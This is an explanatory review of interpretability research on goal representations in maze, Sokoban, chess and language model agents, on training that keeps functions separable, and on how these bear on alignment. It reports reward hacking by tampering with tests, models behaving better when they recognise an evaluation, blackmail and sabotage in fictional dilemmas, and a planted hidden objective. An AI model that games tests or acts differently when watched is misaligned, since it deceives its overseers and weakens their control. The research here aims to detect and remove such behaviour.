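*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tried to change the goal of a network with 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning to reach cheese in 100,000 randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Heading for the corner had worked throughout training, so training had not discouraged it.

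The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the distance from the cheese to the corner. An efficient planner would ignore the straight-line distance, since the walls determine how long the walk is. That distance seemed to affect whether this network reached the cheese, though the researchers were less sure of its effect than of that of the number of steps.

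A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. The activations in 11 of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced these activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely action changed in 11% of cases. The channels therefore mainly convey where the cheese is, but also carry some other information.

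The researchers then removed the cheese and set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at the position of a chosen square. The network often walked toward that part of the maze. They scored each edit by the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of taking the correct action at each step of the direct path:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. With a score of 0.695 on a ten-step path, the network would take every step correctly only about 3% of the time (0.695¹⁰), although it might still arrive after a detour, so the scores should not be read as success rates. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

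The retargeting is also partial in another sense, since the edits changed where the network detected the cheese but may not have changed what it was seeking. When the researchers subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese in another experiment, the network often behaved as if the maze contained no cheese. In a maze, a network that doesn't detect the cheese behaves the same way as one that detects it but doesn't seek it. The difference would matter in an assistant edited to stop flattering its users, because it would still need to recognize what they want.

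Adding a "top-right" vector strengthened the network's pull toward the corner, but subtracting the vector did not weaken it. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly separate. None of these experiments shows that the network plans.

### Plans in Sokoban

Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game without a built-in model of its rules. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which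 it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. Their predictions also improved when the researchers gave the network extra time to compute before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to remove the short route from the plan and start the agent on the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

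| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These edits changed the plan and left the goal alone, since the agent still put every box on a target. Retargeting requires the opposite.

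*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design plans. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned moves, and another eight mostly hold the locations of the targets. The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time until they meet. When a path hits a wall, a negative activation travels back along it and erases it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

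The planner can be changed while the goal stays the same. The original network solved zigzag levels of one type only up to 15 by 15. After the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend its plans by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 by 25.

The network also stores the targets apart from the planned moves, which is encouraging for retargeting. But it does not store another part of its goal, keeping routes short, in a separate place. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, and it usually takes the shorter route. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent a path's length, and that the shorter path is usually chosen because it connects first. When they started the network with a 13-step path and a 7-step path, each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. When the longer path instead had three squares left, it chose the shorter.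 To stop the agent from preferring short routes, a developer would therefore have to change the planner, not just write a new target.

### A chess network that overrides its own plan

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, using 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. A probe could predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy. The researchers also replaced the activations at the square where that move would land with activations from a slightly altered position. In one layer, this reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The evidence covers only one line of play in each puzzle, and only positions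 chosen because they were likely to require looking ahead.

Even where the network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles, but the last layers shifted toward safer play, and 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When steered to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved.

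If a developer changed the goal of only the look-ahead in such a network, the preference for safety would remain and could override the new plan.

Neither chess study separated the goal of winning from the look-ahead. That may be because the goal of chess never changes, so storing it separately wouldn't help the network during training. The cheese in the maze and the targets in Sokoban move from level to level, and both networks represent their locations. Three networks are too few to establish a rule. But if networks mainly separate what varied in training, the parts of a goal that stayed fixed, such as a constant reward for pleasing users, will be the hardest for developers to change.

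### Goals in language model agents

A language model agent usually gets its task from a prompt, so anyone who can change the prompt can change the task. Developers also need to change tendencies that persist across tasks, such as character traits.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. A small classifier could read the goal's location from one layer's activations, with an average error of less than two squares. The model's moves also fit the map that the classifier decoded. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map.

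Changing the map was much harder than reading it. In preliminary experiments, the researchers patched in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Patching a single layer at tokens like those the classifier used had no effect.

The agent was sometimes drawn to an object irrelevant to its goal, much as the maze network was drawn to the corner. When Arghal and colleagues added a key to grids with no door to unlock, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully suppress this association.

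Studies of other internal states found a similar gap between reading a state and changing behavior by editing it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), steering a model's representation of its opponent's strategy shifted the model's play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials in one type of game. The paper still describes the influence of these beliefs on actions as weak. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict fairly well how settled a model was on its next action, but steering that representation produced the intended action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in random directions. A different edit might work better in either case, but a probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether developers can change a goal.

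### One goal or many tendencies?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that we should not expect training to produce a separate "goal slot" and a general engine for pursuing whatever is in it. They point out that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. On this view, an agent's goals are a set of tendencies that different situations activate. Mini and colleagues describe the maze network in similar terms. If this view holds for agents in general, there is no single place to write a new goal.

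One reply is that a general planner is a compact way to handle many situations, so training may favor it for the same reasons that networks learn general rules instead of memorizing examples. Both sides could be partly right, since an agent might have one planner and many tendencies that determine which goal the planner receives.

An experiment could tell these views apart:

1. Find the goal representation using only some kinds of situations.
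2. Write in a new goal that requires steps the old one never did, such as fetching a tool first.
3. Test the agent in other situations, including some where its old habits lead away from the new goal.
4. Compare it with an unedited agent that receives the same goal in the ordinary way, through the prompt or by moving the cheese.

| Measurement | One goal representation | Many tendencies |
|---|---|---|
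| Success in new situations | Close to that of the unedited agent | High in some situations, low in others |
| Steps that only the new goal requires | The agent plans them | Mostly missing, or present only where training practiced them |
| Pull toward the old goal | Disappears | Remains wherever another tendency supports it |

If the agent has one planner and many tendencies that supply its goals, overwriting the goal just before it reaches the planner should work in every situation. Editing any single tendency should work only in the situations that activate it.

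The maze experiments come closest to this test, and they suggest that the network has many tendencies. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner. Some of those failures may be due to cheese-tracking channels that the researchers missed. But the unedited network also failed to reach real cheese in 28.6% of the mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, which an incomplete edit cannot explain.

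## Why training entangles functions, and how to keep them apart

A developer who finds that an agent's goal is spread over many tendencies can keep looking for an edit that changes only the goal, or can train the next network so that its functions are easier to separate. The second option requires some idea of why ordinary training mixes functions.

### Right answers from wrong parts

Suppose a network multiplies two stored numbers, p and q. They should be 2 and 3, but the training loss depends only on how close their product is to 6. At some point p is 2, which is correct, and q is 1. The product is too low, so gradient descent raises both numbers, moving p away from its correct value. After many small steps, the product reaches 6 with p at about 2.77 and q at about 2.16.

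The network now gives the right answer using two wrong parts. If the true value of q later changes to 5 and an editor writes in that number, the network outputs 13.9 instead of 10. Training examples in which q varied while p stayed the same would have corrected the mistake.

Limited capacity also causes entanglement. It leads to superposition and makes networks more likely to reuse weights. The network that learned scrambled digits, for example, started reusing weights once it ran out of unused ones.

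### Skills built on other skills

Some functions are hard to separate because one depends on another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with a task about *parity*, or whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 bits and four switches, and each switch stood for its own set of four bits. The network had to give the parity of all the bits whose switches were on, so it had to check four bits when one switch was on and 16 when all four were.

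The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Twenty-seven learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most within about 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, although they saw five times as many examples of it as the first group did.

The likely explanation is that the first layer finds the parity of each set and the next layer combines the four results. If the sets contain 3, 2, 1 and 2 ones, two of the counts are odd, so the total is even. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task much more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that many narrow skills don't need broad training.

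If the networks do work this way, deleting a simple parity check will also break the composite task, but it may be possible to delete the composite task and keep the simple checks. Flattery could have the same structure. A model has to predict what a user hopes to hear before it can flatter them, so removing that ability would also stop the flattery, while removing the flattery might leave the ability in place.

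Unrelated tasks can become entangled too. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks that used different bits, then tried to keep one composite task and delete the other. They removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the task they wanted to keep, and then trained the network on that task for another 1,000 steps. That was too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the old mechanism had survived.

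When they removed as many neurons as the first task could tolerate, they could often still recover some performance on the other task. The outcome depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks the other task was completely deleted, so the tasks themselves did not require the entanglement. The search was also simple and covered only neurons, whereas Saha and colleagues had found functions that looked mixed when examined by neuron but separate when examined by subspace.

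The researchers had similar trouble with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model they wanted to cut down so that it only predicted Python code. After some retraining, removing random parts worked about as well as removing the parts they had scored as least important for Python. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, they did not find it with these scores.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

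*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training toward a fixed target tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, as the network that learned addition twice does.

Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw identical-looking pictures of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its color. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favorites from 15 pictures, and the program randomly changed the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons, to produce the next 15. The process had no target picture. For the other network, Kumar and colleagues kept the same layout, started from random weights and used gradient training to copy the skull.

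Each neuron has a value for every pixel, so the researchers could display its values as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its final layer.

They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight produces meaningless distortions. As with the two networks for the sliding block, this difference can't be seen in the outputs, which are identical.

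Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the order of learning. The bred skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, and later features built on that symmetry. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which the same kind of breeding algorithm had to match a target picture without human guidance. The algorithm produced larger, more complicated networks, which suggests the fixed target may matter more than the algorithm.

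The breeding process probably also selected for networks that are easy to modify, which ordinary training does not do. Visitors chose among randomly altered pictures, so a network was more likely to have descendants if its altered versions looked coherent.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may have the same problem. When they asked GPT-3 to add up pencils, pens and erasers, it was right all three times, but it was wrong all three times when they used the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. They argue that it may have developed one general way of adding, or several separate ways that all work. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against their hypothesis. Only tests of a model's internal mechanisms can settle the question, and researchers using such tests have found both arithmetic made of many partial rules and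 features shared across languages.

One objection is that the skulls are a toy case. A network that learns a single picture gains little from representing symmetry, whereas a language model sees the same regularities in many different texts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on a huge number of skulls might produce a unified representation. They did rule out some simpler explanations, because the trained network remained disorganized when they used a more standard activation function and when they moved many weights at once in random directions.

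Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, repeated the breeding process with AI models choosing the pictures instead of people. One run produced a rough skull, and its network fell between the other two. Changing a weight usually altered the picture smoothly and left it recognizable as a skull, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye. This is a single network, its skull was cruder from the start, and it differs from the trained network in layout and learning algorithm. The result fits the idea that searching without a fixed target helps, but the other differences could also explain it.

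### Changing goals and costly connections

Earlier experiments with simulated evolution suggest two conditions that favor separate parts. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small networks whose goal kept switching between combinations of the same subproblems. For example, a network might have to report whether both halves of an image contained an object, and later whether at least one half did. These networks developed a module for each subproblem, while networks with a fixed goal generally did not. A network with a separate detector for each half can adapt to the new goal by changing only the part that combines the detectors' outputs.

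Clune and colleagues (2013) evolved modular networks without changing the goal, by penalizing connections. A network had to perform well with few connections, which discouraged unnecessary links between its parts.

Both experiments used evolution on tiny networks, so they are weak evidence about gradient training on large ones. Their results are consistent with those from the maze and Sokoban agents, which had fairly separate representations of the things whose positions changed from level to level.

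A developer could try to use this by varying whatever might need editing later. To make flattery separable, the developer might alternate between training settings that reward flattery and settings that penalize it, keeping everything else the same. But the model would also become practiced at flattery.

### Penalties that favor separation

A more direct approach is to add a term to the training loss. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide a layer's neurons into clusters before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them:

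clusterability = sum of squared weights within clusters ÷ sum of all squared weights

If a matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and each cluster contains one input and its matching output, the clusterability is (9 + 9) ÷ 20, or 0.9. With two equal clusters, a random matrix scores about 0.5. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 produced a score of only 0.6, even when an algorithm chose the clusters afterward.

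With the new term and four clusters, some clusters became both sufficient and necessary for recognizing particular classes, such as deer or trucks. The network still classified more than 95% of the images in each class correctly. GPT-2 small, fine-tuned in the same way, could make most of its correct predictions with one or two clusters switched on, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned version often needed three or four.

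Accuracy fell only slightly in these tests, but the developer can't choose what each cluster does. The cluster that recognized ships also helped with airplanes and birds. In GPT-2 small, the term applied only to the matrices that feed the MLP neurons, so information could still mix elsewhere.

Michaud and colleagues used a *group sparsity* penalty, which aims to empty whole neurons:

penalty = λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

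Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary penalty on squared weights has little effect on weights that are already small. This one pushes a neuron's weights toward zero with the same total force however small they are, so the weights of a neuron that contributes too little reach zero. The researchers applied it while training their parity networks on the one composite task they wanted to keep. Afterward they could remove more neurons without losing that task, and they could no longer recover the other task.

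This penalty suits a developer who wants a model with only one skill. It doesn't work for removing one function from a model that must keep many others, because any skill missing from the additional training may disappear too. In the Llama model, the penalty slightly worsened predictions on Python, and simply removing neurons and retraining was more efficient. Michaud and colleagues did not measure which other skills the language model lost.

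*Sparse-weight transformers* keep nearly all weights at exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that these models perform simple tasks with smaller circuits than ordinary models do, but need much more compute to reach the same ability. Smaller circuits are easier to trace and can overlap less, but two of them may still share the neuron that a developer wants to change.

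### Choosing where a network learns

None of these penalties lets a developer decide in advance which part will hold a particular function. *Gradient routing* does. In this method, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, the developer chooses which parts of the network each training example may update. The basic version replaces an activation a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

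where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the network's output stays the same. If m is 1, training can change the weights behind that activation as usual. If m is 0, it can't change them through that activation.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same blur for all the others. Ordinary training doesn't produce this separation. A network trained normally on only five of the digits could also reconstruct the other five, so the two groups evidently share features.

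Labeling only part of the data can be enough to keep functions apart. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers let the word "California" train several layers through only one dimension of the activations. After training, that dimension was also associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't restricted, an effect they call *absorption*. Once the chosen part of the network handles the labeled examples, it also reduces the error on similar unlabeled ones, which leaves less error to drive learning elsewhere. If developers instead delete the labeled examples from the training data, the network still learns from the ones they missed.

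Deleting the chosen part can still do a lot of damage. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general text. They repaired the model with a little training on general text, then retrained it on two of the biology texts to see how much of the lost ability would return. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on general text. The results depended heavily on which words, neurons and mask strengths they chose.

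### Selective gradient masking, step by step

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version that does less damage. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. A classifier labeled the articles by topic, and the training step depended on the label.

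| Article | When the model makes its prediction | When training updates the weights | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | The whole network runs | Gradients for the general part become zero | Biology part |
| Not biology (10% of the other articles) | The biology part is off | Normal | General part |
| Unlabeled (the remaining articles) | The whole network runs | Normal | Both parts |

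The first row keeps labeled biology out of the general part. The second trains the general part to work without the biology part, so deleting the biology part later does less harm. The third allows for uncertain labels and relies on absorption. When training ends, the researchers set the biology part to zero.

The mask acts on weight gradients, whereas the earlier method blocked gradients at the activations. The earlier method therefore also changes the updates to earlier layers, and it still lets some biology knowledge into weights outside the reserved part.

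Shilov and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the biology tokens it needed to catch up with a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
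| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model took as long to relearn biology as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects, and it kept more knowledge of the related subjects. Unlearning after training, like many edits to stored facts, mostly hid the knowledge. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from being slightly weaker in general, because in the later stages it relearned about as fast as an equally weak model trained without biology articles.

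The method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same performance on general topics, or 5% by another estimate in the paper. The developer also has to choose the subject before training starts.

Absorption worked well in a separate test that aimed to remove Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories. The researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, all of these models are very small, and the researchers measured prediction loss instead of testing what the models could do with the Spanish that remained.

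*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) includes sample stories generated with a related method's removable module on and off. The text stays fluent without the module, but a few samples can't show how cleanly the knowledge separates.

### Can a value be routed?

Flattery is harder to label than biology, which a classifier can recognize by topic. The sentence "This is your best essay yet" may be flattery in one conversation and honest praise in another, so labeling it requires knowing how good the essay is. If all texts about flatterers were routed to a removable part of the model, removing that part could delete the model's understanding of flattery along with its tendency to flatter, and an honest assistant needs that understanding.

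A developer could instead label only clear cases, such as replies that agree with a user's wrong arithmetic answer, and rely on absorption for the rest. The closest evidence that this might work comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to move around a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to diamonds, but most episodes had no label showing which of the two it had reached. The network had two expert parts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an episode had a label, they updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to use it. They trained on all other episodes as usual.

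After training, they switched on only the diamond expert, and the agent headed for diamonds even where there had been no labels. With labels for 5% of the squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. Seeking diamonds and seeking ghosts are closer to goals than to knowledge, and both require the same skill of moving around a grid. But each expert could contain its own copy of that skill, which would be inefficient in a large model.

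Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, extended the idea to cheating in language models. They froze the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and added two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to remove. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, but could also earn the reward by tampering with the test or the problem. A detector recognized one of three ways of cheating. Attempts it flagged updated only the removable neurons, while all other attempts updated both sets. They also trained the model on separate coding problems with the removable neurons turned off.

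The trained model cheated in up to 38% of its attempts with both sets on. Turning off the removable set reduced every type of cheating almost to zero, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, on a version that didn't allow cheating. When the researchers skipped the routing but still removed one set of neurons, the model cheated about 22% of the time. Much of the separation therefore came from the routing, not just from removing neurons.

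Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding agents. Half the records included cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating was labeled. After removal, the model did not cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30% of the tasks under that prompt. The researchers point out that ignoring the user's instruction may itself be undesirable. It may be a side effect that a clean edit would avoid, since the developer may have wanted to remove the tendency to cheat unprompted but keep the ability to follow such a request in a legitimate test. The experiment used one training run per method, and without the prompt to cheat, most methods did about equally well.

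Routing can fail in several ways. The removable neurons may learn part of the wanted skill, which is then lost when they are removed. If the model cheats on every attempt, it never practices the honest solution. The remaining neurons may also learn the kinds of cheating that the detector misses, if these have too little in common with the kind it catches. Cloud and colleagues add that removing a function may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. The parity tasks suggest how this could happen.

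Ward and colleagues' method can't remove values a model learned in pretraining, because it freezes the original weights and routes only what the model learns during the new training. If pretraining already made a model flatter users, removing the added neurons won't change that. The developer would have to route flattery from the start of pretraining, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology, or move it afterward.

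*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into a chosen group of experts in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its many subnetworks, called experts, on each token. Hazardous text updates only the chosen group, while general text updates only the other experts and can't use the chosen group. This is meant to make the other experts gradually lose the hazardous knowledge, because nothing in their training maintains it. To move flattery this way, a developer would need one set of texts that reinforces it and another that doesn't. If ordinary conversations contain unlabeled flattery, training on them will maintain it in the other experts.

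## Which approaches to alignment need separate mechanisms

Giving a network a removable part for flattery takes extra compute and carefully labeled data. Whether a developer needs such a part depends on the plan for aligning the model. A plan to correct a finished model by editing one value at a time rests on four premises:

1. The developer can find an edit that changes the target value, for example so that the model stops flattering users.
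2. The edit spares the model's other values and abilities.
3. Both results hold on inputs that nobody has tested.
4. Both results survive further training.

Separately modifiable mechanisms would make the first two premises true on the inputs tested, but the plan needs more than that. If testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and find no flattery in the answers, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000). A million answers could still include up to about 1,000 flattering ones.

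Unusual prompts are a bigger problem. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Developers can't safely test a model in these situations, so they have to extrapolate from its behavior in harmless ones. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

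Developers also keep training models after correcting them, so flattery may return even after a clean edit if later training rewards answers that users like. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This could help developers predict when flattery might return.

### Limited side effects can be enough

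If sparing the rest means that nothing else may change at all, the second premise is stricter than alignment requires. Developers can instead set a limit for each of the model's other functions:

side effect on function i ≤ limit i

Full independence sets the limit on every side effect to zero. A realistic developer would tolerate a large change in sentence length but almost none in the model's willingness to help with fraud. They would accept an edit that makes every answer slightly longer, but not one that changes only one answer in 10,000 from a refusal into help with fraud, even though the second edit's average side effect is much smaller.

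Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a standard of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty. They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, combined over three to five tests of the same fault. A method had to improve the model's results on every test, or it scored zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's performance on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

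For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, but this figure is probably a little high because it comes from the best of many attempts. Training against only one test did not generalize.

The limit on side effects was fairly loose. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for an ability fell entirely below the original model's interval. If each interval extended two points either side of the score, a drop of almost four points could pass. The three ability tests also provide little evidence about other values. In a further experiment, however, the agents reduced ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They did not need to separate the faults, because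 entanglement between two faults is harmless if correcting one also corrects the other.

### How the approaches differ

Editing is only one way to align a model, and other approaches need less separation.

| Approach | What should change | What should stay the same | Effect of entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one value in a finished model | That value | Other values and abilities | Side effects |
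| Remove a capability | That capability | Other capabilities | Damage to whatever depends on the removed part |
| Audit a model's reasons | Nothing | Everything | False alarms and missed problems |
| Train the whole character | Many values together | Abilities | Lessons spread, whether good or bad |
| Restrict the model from outside | Nothing in the network | Everything in the network | None |

Editing a value depends most on separate mechanisms, because it requires all four premises to hold and nobody can list every other value that the edit should leave unchanged. Replacing a planning agent's goal is a demanding case, because the goal must also be separate from the planner.

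Removing a capability requires separation in one direction only, which is half of a double dissociation. Suppose that the skill of designing a dangerous virus depends on knowledge of general biology, so that removing the knowledge would also destroy the skill. This doesn't matter, because the developer only needs to remove the skill while keeping the knowledge.

This asymmetry helps developers, because dangerous skills are often more specialized than the knowledge behind them. But a model that keeps the underlying knowledge may relearn the skill quickly, so developers have to test how much training it takes to bring the skill back. In small models, methods that prepare for removal from the start of training have done well on such tests. According to Anthropic, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* aims to isolate dual-use knowledge, which has both helpful and harmful applications,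 in modules that can be switched on or off. Controlling access this way is harder than deleting knowledge, because a module must still work for trusted users when it is on, and switching it off must leave the rest of the model intact.

### Reading without rewriting

Auditing a model means looking for the reasons behind its behavior, such as a hidden aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring a model, modifying it and predicting its behavior as separate goals. Of these, only modifying a model requires parts that someone can rewrite.

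An auditor needs a rule that recovers a property from the model's activations. Overlap between two features' directions is a smaller problem for auditing than for steering, because the auditor can measure one feature along a direction perpendicular to the other. Measuring also leaves the model unchanged, so a mistake results in a missed problem or a false alarm rather than damage to the model. Auditing still needs some separation, because if a model represents telling a lie and writing a story about a liar in the same way, a monitor for lies will also flag the story.

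Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden misaligned objective, then asked teams who had not been told the objective to discover it. The teams could do this without being able to remove the objective.

Some features may be readable but have little effect on what the model does. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behavior. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) treats the gap between reading a model and changing its behavior as a shortcoming of current methods, which "rarely connect understanding to action". Barez proposes a system that would let experts in other fields question a model and then order specific corrections. Those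 corrections would again require parts that someone can rewrite.

The edit in the Sonnet 4.5 audit was temporary and used only during testing, so most side effects were harmless. But if subtracting the vector made the model misbehave more for reasons unrelated to recognizing tests, the 8% rate would be too high. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size is one way to check for this. The rate could also be too low, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests.

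Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved toward this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand networks by splitting them into components. It now concentrates on nearer-term safety research, including monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write out. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

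### Training a whole character

Developers who train a model's whole character want many values to change together. They don't need separate mechanisms for honesty and kindness, though they do need to preserve the model's abilities. Entanglement can help them, because training on one situation may then improve behavior in others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such lessons generalize. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could act on its own and had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared versions of the model fine-tuned on different data.

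| Fine-tuning data | Amount of text | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

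The advice data looked least like the test. In the data, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, while in the test the model had to act, using software tools. Yet this data worked as well as a set of text about similar dilemmas that was 28 times as large. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on the audit.

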